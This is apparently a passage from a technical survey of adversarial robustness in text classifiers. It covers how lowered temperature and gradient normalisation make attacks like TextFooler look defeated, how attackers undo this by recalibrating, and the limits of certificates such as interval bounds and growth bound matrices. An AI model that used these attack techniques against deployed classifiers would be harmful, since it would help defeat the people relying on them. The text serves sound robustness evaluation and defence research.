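Ordinary models use T = 1. Dividing both scores by the same positive number never changes which is larger, so temperature changes the confidence but not the predicted category. The review "Perfect performance by the actor" has a score gap of 4.6, which gives a confidence of 99% at T = 1. At T = 10 the gap shrinks to 0.46 and the confidence to 61%. At T = 0.1 the gap is 46, and the confidence differs from 100% by about one part in 10²⁰. The version with "spotless" has a negative gap, so the classifier gets it wrong at all three temperatures.

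But an attack may no longer find that version. Suppose deleting "perfect" lowers the gap from 4.6 to 2.6. At T = 1, the probability drops from 99% to 93%, so TextFooler ranks the word as important. At T = 0.1, both probabilities are within a hundred-billionth of 1, so the deletion seems to make no difference.

With two categories, this effect probably depends on rounding. In exact arithmetic, a larger gap always means a higher probability, so TextFooler would rank words and choose replacements in the same order at any temperature. But software usually stores these probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round the probability to exactly 1 for any gap above about 17, leaving no differences for TextFooler to compare. Raina and colleagues ranked the words of each review twice, once with the ordinary model and once with the same model at a very low temperature. The average correlation between TextFooler's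 two rankings was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order.

Attacks that follow gradients have a similar problem, because the gradient of the probability is almost zero wherever the model is extremely confident, as in the logistic example with its weights multiplied by five. Researchers who work on images call this gradient masking.

### What remains after recalibration

Since temperature changes no prediction, an attacker who can read the model's scores can undo the effect:

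1. On a set of labelled texts, find the temperature that minimises the average of −log p(y | s), so that the confidence roughly matches the accuracy.
2. Attack a copy of the model that uses this temperature.
3. Give the altered texts to the original model.

Any text that fools the copy also fools the original. The table shows DeBERTa's results on Rotten Tomatoes, the dataset of film-review snippets that other papers call MR. All figures are averages over several training runs.

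| Model | Clean accuracy | Average confidence | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| The same model, temperature lowered | 89.0% | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Projected gradient training | 88.2% | 97.6% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| FreeLB | 88.7% | not given | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 88.6% | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
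| Projected gradient training, normalised gradients | 88.6% | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |

Lowering the temperature tripled the ordinary model's accuracy under attack, but recalibration removed the whole gain. Lowering the temperature also raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 21.0% to 45.8% on these reviews, and DeBERTa's from 31.6% to 84.8% on news. Few published defences score as well, even though this change doesn't make any prediction more robust.

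### Gradient normalisation

A detail of training can unintentionally have the same effect as lowering the temperature. Raina and colleagues noticed this in DDi-AT, a method that searches for several perturbations of each text and combines their gradients into one update. Its models were almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction. The cause was a step that rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each parameter update. Removing this step lowered average confidence from 99.97% to 97.0%. Replacing it with gradient clipping, the more common practice of shortening only gradients that exceed a limit, gave 97.2%.

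Raina and colleagues do not explain why normalisation makes a model overconfident. A likely reason is that texts the model already classifies well produce very small gradients, which normalisation scales up to the same length as the gradients from texts it misclassifies. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart long after the predictions are right.

The last two rows of the table show how misleading this can be. Normalised projected gradient training appears to improve on ordinary training by 40 points, but the entire gain disappears after recalibration. Some of the protection against other attacks was real. Under the synonym attack PWWS, the recalibrated model had an accuracy of 25.2%, compared with 21.4% for normalised training without perturbations. Under DeepWordBug, which changes letters, the figures were 25.7% and 21.1%.

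The illusion of robustness in DDi-AT shrank as the search for perturbations used more steps. With three steps, accuracy under PWWS was 61.1% before recalibration and 23.1% after. With seven, it was 40.1% before and 31.2% after, so the seven-step version would have been more robust despite its lower published score. Before recalibration, results at some settings varied by more than ten points between runs, but the recalibrated seven-step result varied by only 1.3 points.

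### Ordinary projected gradient training and FreeLB

These results do not discredit perturbation terms in general. Projected gradient training without gradient normalisation barely raised the model's confidence above the baseline, from 97.1% to 97.6%. Raina and colleagues give no average confidence for FreeLB, but recalibration changed its accuracy under TextFooler by only 0.01 points. Training can in principle lower the penalty from a perturbation term by making the model more confident, but that does not seem to have happened much on this dataset.

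The remaining gains are real but small. Under TextFooler, projected gradient training gained 2.1 points, or about 22 of 1,066 reviews, and FreeLB gained 1.7 points, no more than its standard deviation between runs. Both gained more against the other attacks. Under PWWS, the baseline scored 20.4%, projected gradient training 26.7% and FreeLB 24.6%. Under DeepWordBug, the scores were 20.1%, 26.1% and 24.5%, respectively. Recalibration barely changed these figures either.

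The gains also depend on the data. On news, projected gradient training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 45.9%, and FreeLB raised it to 44.1%. On tweets classified by emotion, both lowered it from 5.8% to 4.9%. The recalibrated results for ordinary training methods cover only film reviews, so the larger gain on news still needs the same check. These settings limited total perturbations to 0.2. Li and colleagues used larger perturbations in FreeLB++ and protected BERT far better, so recalibrating FreeLB++ is more important.

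Long training is another reason to check a model's confidence. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT for up to 100 passes through the data. The loss on perturbed training texts reached zero within a few passes, while the loss on perturbed test texts kept rising. A training loss near zero requires very high confidence in the right labels, so a method that left confidence normal after five passes might not do so after 30 or 100.

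### The benchmark of Wang and Lin

Wang and Lin tested the same perturbation terms with the same default settings and added, as controls, several defences that perturb nothing. Label smoothing changes the target labels, Flooding-X keeps the training loss from falling too low, and high-temperature training divides the scores by 10 during training only. If these defences protect a model as well as a perturbation term does, training on perturbed inputs may not be the reason for the protection.

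The table covers BERT on SST-2. TextBugger is an attack that can change either letters or whole words.

| Training | Perturbs inputs | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% |
| Projected gradient | yes | 92.6% | 8.7% | 34.3% |
| FreeLB | yes | 92.0% | 8.6% | 31.8% |
| TAVAT | yes | 92.6% | 10.7% | 34.3% |
| Flooding-X | no | 89.8% | 11.6% | 30.4% |
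| Label smoothing | no | 91.8% | 12.3% | 39.2% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | no | 91.2% | 15.5% | 39.4% |
| High temperature | no | 91.7% | 41.6% | 50.9% |

Adding the perturbation terms raised accuracy under TextFooler by two to four points. Across three models and four classification datasets, TAVAT raised accuracy under this attack in 11 of 12 cases, while projected gradient training and FreeLB each raised it in eight. Effects this small can evidently change sign between studies. For DeBERTa on the short film reviews, projected gradient training lowered accuracy under the attack from 9.9% to 5.4%, but Raina and colleagues measured a small gain using the same reviews and training settings, apparently with a different version of DeBERTa.

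High-temperature training scores far higher than the other defences, but its score is not evidence of real robustness. Wang and Lin ran the attacks with TextAttack's default settings and do not mention recalibrating the model first. They say the method corrects overconfidence by softening the model's predictions, but it softens them only during training. To reach a low loss at T = 10, the model has to push its logits much further apart, and when the temperature returns to 1, these wider gaps make its predictions extremely confident.

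Raina and colleagues, who proposed the method, measured how much of the gain is false. At a training temperature of 200, DeBERTa scored 56.6% under TextFooler before recalibration and 26.8% after it. The same training at T = 1 gave 18.8%, so roughly four fifths of the apparent gain disappeared. BERT, at a training temperature of 10 on the short film reviews, allows a closer comparison with the benchmark. Wang and Lin found a rise from 3.9% to 35.3% without recalibration, while Raina and colleagues found a rise from 21.0% to 25.9% with it.

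Wang and Lin also treat the number of queries an attack makes to the model as a sign of robustness. On SST-2, TextFooler needed 148 queries per text against the high-temperature model and 90 against the undefended one. The attack would also use more queries if its search were misdirected, so the count cannot distinguish that from robustness.

The part of the gain that survives recalibration has no firm explanation. Raina and colleagues suggest that wider score gaps force an attacker to make a larger change. But multiplying every score by ten widens the gaps tenfold without moving any decision boundary, so the gaps must also have grown relative to the model's slopes. The gain does not always appear. On the full set of news articles, a training temperature of 20 lowered recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. With only 10,000 training articles, it raised accuracy from 32.3%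 to 38.3%. On film reviews, adding perturbation terms to high-temperature training did not help. High-temperature training reached 26.8% on its own, 25.2% with FreeLB and 24.6% with projected gradient training.

### Label smoothing

Ordinary training uses a target probability of 100% for the correct label, which no finite score gap can reach, so the gaps keep growing. Label smoothing sets a lower target. With K categories and a smoothing factor α, the target is 1 − α + α/K for the correct label and α/K for each other label. For two categories and α = 0.45, the targets are 77.5% and 22.5%, which a score gap of 1.24 produces exactly. Adversarial label smoothing assigns all of α to the label with the lowest predicted probability. With two categories, this lowers the correct label's target to 55% and the ideal gap to 0.2.

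In *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022), Yang, Roth and colleagues tested the method on BERT with α = 0.45. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. SemAttack is a word-level attack that uses the model's gradients.

| Data | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, smoothed | SemAttack, ordinary | SemAttack, smoothed |
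|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.4% | 88.9% | 86.4% | 54.1% |
| Restaurant reviews | 99.3% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 36.2% |
| News | 88.3% | 77.5% | 52.7% | 30.5% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 96.5% | 96.2% | 99.1% | 91.9% |

Smoothing helped much more against the gradient-based attack, which could be a sign of gradient masking. Studies of images give reason to suspect this. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argues that smoothing brings the slopes of the different scores closer together and so makes a model more robust, at least to gradient-based attacks. But *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that smoothing "does not bring real robustness or stable robustness", because larger steps, restarts and different starting points break the defence. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also attributes inflated robustness scores to gradient masking by label smoothing.

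The TextFooler results on two-category data are easier to trust. A gap near 1.24 is far too small for probabilities to round to 1, and without that rounding, temperature does not affect how TextFooler ranks words and replacements. The recalibration results for ordinary models support this, since changing the temperature moved their accuracy by no more than 0.02 points. The drop in attack success rate on SST-2 from 96.4% to 88.9% is therefore probably real, and corresponds to a rise in accuracy under attack from about 3% to 10%.

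This makes label smoothing a demanding control. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, it beat FreeLB under TextFooler in 10 of 12 cases and tied in one, with little extra computation. The modest protection that a short perturbation gives on SST-2 is therefore not evidence that perturbing the inputs matters. Perturbation terms did better on other tasks. For BERT on MRPC, FreeLB reached 11.5% and label smoothing 6.3%, from a baseline of 2.3%. For RoBERTa on multiple-choice questions about social situations, TAVAT reached 62.3% and label smoothing 59.8%, from a baseline of 58.0%. The benchmark does not include FreeLB++, whose longer perturbations would be a better match for this control.

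### Flooding-X

Flooding is a way to stop training from driving the loss to zero. It replaces the average loss J of a batch of texts with

|J − b| + b,

where b is a small positive number called the flood level. While J is above b, training proceeds as usual. When J falls below b, the sign of the gradient reverses and the update raises the loss again.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, argue that this leads to flat minima. Suppose one update of step size η lowers the loss and the next raises it. If g is the gradient with respect to the weights θ, the two updates almost cancel, and what remains is approximately

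θₙ₊₁ ≈ θₙ₋₁ − ½η² ∇‖g‖².

Near the flood level, training therefore reduces the squared length of the gradient, which amounts to looking for a flatter region of the loss. The derivation assumes that both updates use the same loss function, but in practice successive batches contain different texts. It also concerns the gradient with respect to the weights, so it does not directly show how changes to the input affect the model.

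Results depend heavily on b, and Flooding-X adds a rule for choosing it. The rule compares gradients from different batches and categories and sets b to the training loss at the point where they stop agreeing, which the paper treats as a sign that overfitting is about to begin. However, the paper is inconsistent, because its definition links overfitting to negative agreement while the caption to its graph links it to positive agreement.

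Three studies have measured the effect for BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler. Zhu and Rao tested plain flooding at three flood levels from the Flooding-X paper.

| Study | Ordinary | Flooding | FreeLB | TAVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10.8% | 26.4% plain, 34.9% Flooding-X | 15.4% | 19.6% |
| Zhu and Rao | 7.0% | 4.1% to 7.5% plain | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| Wang and Lin | 6.6% | 11.6% Flooding-X | 8.6% | 10.7% |

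In the first study, flooding, which never perturbs an input, protected BERT far better than any perturbation term. Zhu and Rao write that their results contradict this. Wang and Lin's results support them, since Flooding-X lowered accuracy under TextFooler in five of 12 cases. When Zhu and Rao added flooding to perturbation training, it raised FreeLB's accuracy from 8.9% to 11.9% but lowered TAVAT's from 14.6% to 11.2%.

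Training time may account for part of the conflict. Liu and colleagues trained for ten epochs and saw robustness rise steeply from the seventh epoch, but Wang and Lin stopped after four. Choosing the best flood level for each dataset probably also favoured plain flooding in the first study.

Extreme confidence is a third possibility, because none of the three studies describes recalibration. A flood level doesn't rule it out, because it limits only the average loss of a batch. If one text in a batch of 32 has a loss of 3.2 and the other 31 have losses of almost zero, the average is 0.1, and the model could be extremely confident about all 31. Recalibrating the Flooding-X models would settle whether the 34.9% reflects real robustness. Until then, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) goes further than the evidence when it describes flooding as a method that improves robustness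 through a smooth parameter landscape.

### How to test whether a gain is real

Fitting a temperature to labelled texts takes little computation and exposes overconfident models, but it can miss underconfident ones. Raina and colleagues also raised DeBERTa's temperature until its average confidence was 50.00007%. In 32-bit arithmetic, only about a dozen distinct values lie between that figure and 50%. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 21.0%, and ordinary recalibration did not lower it (21.9%). On news data, the same change raised accuracy from 31.6% to 59.2%.

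Their remedy is to search for the temperature at which an attack lowers accuracy the most. They ran DeepWordBug at a series of temperatures on a separate set of texts, narrowing in on the most damaging one. At that temperature, TextFooler brought the underconfident model's accuracy back down to 17.8%. The search takes much longer than fitting a temperature, and its many similar queries might attract attention from an online service, though detection doesn't matter to someone evaluating their own model. If the model has only two categories, the evaluator could also have the attack compare score gaps instead of probabilities, which would avoid the rounding problem.

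More elaborate recalibration is not necessarily better. Raina and colleagues tried Platt scaling, which fits more parameters than temperature scaling, and found it unstable. After this scaling, the overconfident DeBERTa averaged 34.6% accuracy under TextFooler, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs.

Testing a model on texts altered to fool another model is a poor substitute for recalibrating it. When Raina and colleagues tested DDi-AT on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary DeBERTa, it classified 52.5% correctly, close to the 56.5% it scored when TextFooler attacked it directly. Recalibration cut its accuracy under direct attack to 18.4%. Wang and colleagues tested InfoBERT on reused texts of this kind, so its high scores could hide the same weakness.

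Temperature is only one of the things that can mislead an attack. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* describes a defence called AdvFooler, which adds random noise to every layer each time the model classifies a text, with the stated aim of confusing the attacker's search. Changing the temperature would not remove that noise, so an evaluator would have to query the model repeatedly on each candidate text and average the results before deciding which word to replace.

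## Guarantees proved for small text classifiers

A certificate is a proof that, for one particular text, no replacement on the allowed list can change the classifier's prediction. It does not depend on any attack, so it avoids the problem that a misdirected attack can make a weak model look robust.

### What a certificate proves

For very short texts, it is possible to prove that a classifier is robust by checking every allowed change. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* for single sentences from film reviews, allowing up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" then has 2,951 possible versions, and the most for any test sentence is about 1.4 million. The table shows how a small convolutional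 network performed under the HotFlip attack and under the exhaustive check.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under HotFlip | Correct on every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Trained against HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Training against HotFlip seemed to protect three quarters of the sentences, but two thirds of those still had a version that fooled the model and that HotFlip had not found. The gap was much smaller when the attacker replaced words with synonyms (76.8% of sentences seemed protected and 74.6% were), probably because no sentence then had more than 5,136 versions.

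Longer texts have too many versions for this kind of checking. With at most eight synonyms per word, a film review in the standard IMDB collection has a median of 10³¹ versions (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*). The share of reviews that are safe from every version is therefore unknown, but accuracy under attack gives an upper limit and certified accuracy gives a lower one, since some reviews may be safe even though the proof fails for them.

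### Interval bound propagation

Both papers compute certificates with interval bound propagation, which replaces the enormous set of versions with a larger set that is easier to handle. For synonyms it works as follows:

1. For each word, find the smallest and largest value that each entry of its embedding takes across the word and its synonyms. These ranges form a box around the embeddings.
2. For each layer in turn, compute the smallest and largest value that each output could take, given the ranges of its inputs.
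3. Compare the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the correct label still wins, the certificate holds.

A linear layer's output is lowest when each input with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the top. With weights of 2 and −1 and two inputs between 0.5 and 1, the output lies between 0 and 1.5. The box formed by these ranges may have corners where there is no word, so the bounds can be looser than those from a synonym hull.

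Later layers add further slack because the method treats every range as independent. Suppose two units in a layer both copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the computed range runs from −1 to 1. Without special training, the bounds are so loose that Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of film reviews for an ordinary convolutional network.

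They therefore put the bound into the training loss,

(1 − κ) L + κ L̄,

where L̄ is the upper bound on the worst-case loss and κ is its weight. Unlike the gradient searches in FreeLB and projected gradient training, this perturbation term never underestimates the worst-case loss.

After this training, the convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy of 75.0% under a genetic attack, so its true robust accuracy on those reviews lies between the two. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours. But clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. The network scored only 86% even on its own training reviews, so training for the guarantee had made it underfit.

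Much of the success in certifying these models depends on where the word vectors lie. Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer that rearranges the vectors before the method draws the boxes, and without it they could certify at most 52.2% of their development reviews. Huang and colleagues found that adjusting vectors to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart increased the share of sentences they could certify by up to 33.2%. This supports the idea that rearranging embeddings can make a model more robust, at least when the arrangement follows a synonym list.

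Giving all synonyms the same vector would make certificates trivial but would destroy too much information. When Jia and colleagues grouped words by following chains of neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, including both "good" and "bad".

The typo results above come from applying interval methods to a model that reads characters, although Goyal and colleagues describe the methods as inapplicable to such models. Network depth is a more serious limit, and Huang and colleagues warn that the bounds probably loosen with every added layer.

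### Growth bound matrices

Interval bounds have to be computed afresh for every text. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud propose a bound that depends only on the model. Let F be a function with inputs x₁, x₂, … and outputs F₁, F₂, …. A growth bound matrix M for F has one row per output and one column per input, and its entries satisfy

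|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ at every point x in the domain.

Each entry is thus a ceiling on how steeply one output can respond to one input. If a perturbation δ changes the input, every output obeys

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

The proof uses the mean value theorem, by which the change in Fᵢ equals δ multiplied by the gradient at some point between x and x + δ. The theorem does not identify that point, but M limits the gradient everywhere. The small-radius formula for a perturbation term is only approximate because it uses the gradient at the clean text. This inequality holds for perturbations of any size within the domain, but it assumes the steepest slope throughout.

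For example, suppose a classifier gives the correct label a score of 2.0 and the other label 1.2, and that the row of M for each score is (0.2, 0.1). If the allowed replacements change each of the two inputs by at most 1, each score can move by at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. In the worst case the scores become 1.7 and 1.5, so the correct label still scores higher and the prediction is certified. If each score could move by 0.5, the worst case would be 1.5 against 1.7 and the prediction would not be certified. An attack might still be impossible, because the replacement that lowers one score may not raise the other.

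Bouri and Saoud also state that the largest entry of M limits how much the whole function can stretch distances. This is true if the size of a perturbation is the sum of the changes to all inputs. It is not always true if the size is the largest single change, as in SMART, and the entries in each row then have to be added up. For example, if F = x₁ + x₂, both entries of M are 1, but raising both inputs by 1 changes F by 2.

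To make M small, training minimises

(1 − β) L + β Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ,

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty needs no search, no perturbed texts and no synonym list.

### Formulas for three architectures

M is easiest to find for S4, a state space model that reads a text word by word and updates a running summary of it. Bouri and Saoud describe each update as linear, so the slopes are constants and the entries of M are the absolute values of products of the model's weight matrices.

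Their convolutional network slides filters over windows of three to five words and keeps the strongest response of each filter. Neither ReLU nor taking the strongest response can amplify a change, so the entry of M for a given filter and input is the largest absolute weight that the filter could apply to that input. In an LSTM, gates multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so Bouri and Saoud find the range of each factor and combine the ranges, much as interval bound propagation does.

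The convolutional bound covers the whole text, but it becomes needlessly loose when many words change. If twenty replaced words could each change a filter's response by 0.1, the bound allows a total change of 2. But no window contains more than five words, so the strongest response can change by at most 0.5.

For the LSTM and S4, the formulas describe a single step, which takes the current word and a summary of everything before it as inputs. A certificate for the whole text would have to apply the bound at every step, because replacing an early word changes all the later summaries. If a change in the summary could grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, the bound on the first word's effect would grow about 190 million times over 200 words. With a factor of 0.9, it would shrink almost to zero.

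Bouri and Saoud compute M for only the last step in each reading direction of the LSTM, rather than carrying the bound through the sequence. By itself, this limits the effect of replacing the last word or the first. It also helps explain why training an LSTM with their method took 25 seconds per pass through the film reviews, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds, which have to go through every word.

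M also covers only the features that the LSTM or the filters produce, not the final layer that turns them into scores. In the convolutional network, shrinking the filter weights and biases and enlarging the final layer's weights to match would therefore lower the penalty without changing any prediction. Training also used weight decay, which discourages large weights in the final layer but does not rule out this rescaling. Miyato and colleagues closed a similar loophole by normalising their embeddings.

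### Which accuracies the papers report

The table shows results on IMDB film reviews. PSO is a word-substitution attack that searches for harmful combinations of replacements, while PWWS replaces one word at a time. The BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads each review in both directions.

| Training | CNN: clean | CNN: PWWS | CNN: PSO | BiLSTM: clean | BiLSTM: PWWS | BiLSTM: PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
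| Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 89.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 84.3% | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| Growth bound matrix | 90.2% | 76.3% | 84.3% | 89.6% | 76.8% | 84.3% |

Bouri and Saoud call the 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" and put it 16.7 points above interval bounds. The numbers match the accuracy under PSO in the last column, measured on 1,000 randomly chosen test reviews. The 84.3% is therefore an upper limit on robustness, whereas a certified accuracy would be a lower limit. Bouri and Saoud report no certificates for any test text, while Jia and colleagues did compute the guarantee for interval bounds, so the comparison gives no reason to think that growth bound matrices guarantee more.

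The method looks strong as an ordinary defence, matching or beating the others under every attack in the table. The other defences reduced clean accuracy, whereas this one raised it in three of the four models. The gain was 0.5 points in both film-review models and 0.2 points in the convolutional network that sorts Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points for the BiLSTM on the same questions. These changes are small, and the penalty on sensitivity alone produced them.

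Training roughly halved the sum of the entries of M for the BiLSTM, from 96.5 to 45.3, yet accuracy under attack rose from under 1% to over 76%. The inequality does not predict such a large gain in protection from such a modest change. S4, the model with the exact formula for each step, had the least protection, with accuracy of 49.4% under PWWS and 42.6% under PSO.

Extreme confidence could have inflated some of these scores, and Bouri and Saoud do not describe recalibrating their models. For the other defences in the table, accuracy was almost the same under PSO and PWWS. With growth bound matrices, PSO reduced accuracy on the film reviews by about eight points less than PWWS did, although it searches more widely. Its search may have been misdirected, which rerunning the attack after recalibration could test.

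Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler for a model built on BERT, compared with 45.3% for FreeLB++. BERT supplied the word vectors and its weights stayed fixed during training, while the penalty applied only to the smaller network on top. The result is not a guarantee for BERT, because replacing one word can change BERT's output for every other word in the review, and M does not limit that change. The FreeLB++ figure also matches the one in an earlier study by Li and colleagues, who set their own limits on TextFooler, so the two models may have faced different attacks.

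### Adding a bound on curvature

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend the method to second derivatives. Their smooth growth bound tensor T has an entry for each output and each pair of inputs, with

|∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ| ≤ Tᵢⱼₖ at every point in the domain.

The new inequality is

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

They say this gives tighter certificates, but the first sum is already a valid bound on its own. The second sum is never negative, so adding it can only loosen the bound.

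Second derivatives could make the bound tighter if the first sum used the actual slope at the clean text instead of M. The proof starts from that slope but then replaces it with M, which can be much larger. For example, the function tanh, which LSTMs use, has a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative of at most 0.77, but its slope at x = 2 is only 0.071.

| Perturbation at x = 2 | Largest true change | M alone | M plus curvature | Actual slope plus curvature |
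|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.202 | 1.000 | 1.385 | 0.456 |

Once the perturbation exceeds about 2.4, M alone becomes the tighter bound again, so a good certificate would use whichever is smaller.

This repair would not work for the convolutional network, because the network keeps only the strongest response of each filter. When a different window becomes the strongest, the slope can jump, which no limit on second derivatives accounts for. For example, the function max(0, x) has zero slope and zero second derivative at x = −0.1, so the repaired bound would allow no change in output, yet moving to x = 0.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.1. The published inequality holds only because M alone covers the jump. Bouri and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and recommend averaging the responses instead.

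Since the inequality is not tighter, any advantage of S-GBT must come from how the extra penalty changes the model during training. The paper's main evidence is 90.7% accuracy on Yahoo questions under the PSO attack, 23.4 points above growth bound matrices. The paper calls this accuracy certified, but again there are no certificates, and the bound for the LSTM covers only the last step in each direction.

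The two figures also appear to be shares of different things. S-GBT's score of 90.7% is higher than its clean accuracy of 63.3% on these questions because Bouri and colleagues tested only questions that the model had classified correctly before the attack. The earlier paper describes its test texts as a random sample, and the new comparison reuses its scores unchanged. Multiplying S-GBT's score by its clean accuracy puts both methods on roughly the same basis.

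| Model and data | S-GBT: clean | S-GBT under PSO, share of correct texts | S-GBT under PSO, estimated share of all texts | Growth bound matrix under PSO, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, film reviews | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73% | 84.3% |
| BiLSTM, film reviews | 88.4% | 92.4% | 82% | 84.3% |
| CNN, Yahoo | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57% | 67.3% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo | 66.4% | 89.8% | 60% | 68.6% |

On this basis the simpler method does better in all four cases. The same holds under the other two attacks in the paper, although the differences for the BiLSTM on film reviews are small. The curvature penalty's clearest effect was on clean accuracy, which fell by 9 to 11 points in the convolutional networks, though part of that drop may come from replacing ReLU with tanh.

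### Certificates for character edits

Inserting or deleting a letter changes the length of the text, so there is no vector δ to put into these inequalities. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, measure the change by the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. They prove that, in a convolutional classifier, the gap between two scores changes by at most G for every such edit, where

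G = (size of the final layer's weights) × (a factor for each convolutional layer) × (a factor for the character vectors).

Each layer's factor is the sum of the norms of its weight matrices. The factor for the character vectors is the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between any two, whichever is greater. Dividing the score gap by G and rounding down gives the number of edits that cannot change the prediction. With a gap of 0.8 and G = 0.3, the guarantee covers two edits.

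This bound covers every step from the characters to the final scores, so it avoids both gaps in growth bound matrices. Computing it takes only one pass through the model per text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the classifier to keep G at 1 and certified 38.80% of news articles against one edit and 13.93% against two.

Huang and colleagues found that 87.1% of articles from the same collection were safe from two typos, but their attacker could only replace a character with one from a neighbouring key. A certificate covers only the changes the attacker is allowed to make, and the percentage of articles certified as safe falls quickly as more changes are allowed.

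### Why the bounds do not reach ordinary transformers

BERT and other transformers rely on self-attention, in which each word's new vector is a weighted average of vectors from the whole text. The weights come from dot products between the words' vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the output of dot-product attention can change arbitrarily steeply with its input if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Such a layer therefore has no growth bound matrix with finite entries unless its inputs are bounded.

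To see why, suppose each vector is a single number, and a word at x attends to two other words, at c and −c. The softmax gives them weights in proportion to exp(cx) and exp(−cx), so the output is c · tanh(cx), whose slope at x = 0 is c². Raising c from 1 to 10 therefore raises the slope from 1 to 100. When the other words are far apart, a slight change in x shifts the attention from one to the other and changes the output a lot.

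*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that assuming bounded inputs is no great restriction, because real vocabularies are finite and so word embeddings cannot be arbitrarily large. Within a bounded region, attention has finite sensitivity. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the known bounds on this sensitivity grow with the length of the text and the size of the vectors. Recent work has tightened these bounds by a factor of about the square root of the length.

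A finite bound can still be too large to certify anything. Bounds for successive layers multiply, so a factor of 10 per layer would become 10¹² over the 12 layers of the standard BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bound propagation gave no usable result on BERT, because its bounds grow exponentially with depth.

Some models that use attention can be certified. Jia and colleagues certified 72.4% of test pairs for a shallow attention model that compares two sentences. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) also describes a variant of attention that uses the distance between vectors instead of their dot product, which keeps its sensitivity bounded even on unbounded inputs. Using this variant in BERT would mean replacing the attention that BERT learned in pre-training.

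Other certificates exist for transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite methods that track how units vary together, which makes their bounds tighter than interval bounds. They also cite randomised smoothing, which pools results over randomly altered copies of a text. Its guarantee holds only with high probability and applies to the pooled classifier, not to a single run of the network. The first kind of method could in principle show how many texts a small transformer trained with FreeLB classifies safely.

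### From one text to unseen texts

A certificate covers a single text, but a defence should also work on new texts. The simplest way to estimate how often it will is to count certificates on a random test set. Jia and colleagues' figure of 74.2% comes from 1,000 film reviews, so its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The estimate applies to new reviews from the same source and requires no theory of how the model learned.

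Theory has to explain why low loss on perturbed training texts should carry over to new ones. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, start from a standard statistical bound. With probability at least 1 − η over the choice of n training examples, every model in a given class satisfies

worst-case loss on new data ≤ worst-case loss in training + 2B·C + 3B √(log(2/η) / 2n).

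B is the largest possible loss. C, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the models' worst-case losses on the training data can match a random pattern of plus and minus signs. A class of models that can match any pattern can memorise any training data, so its training results don't show how well it will perform on new data.

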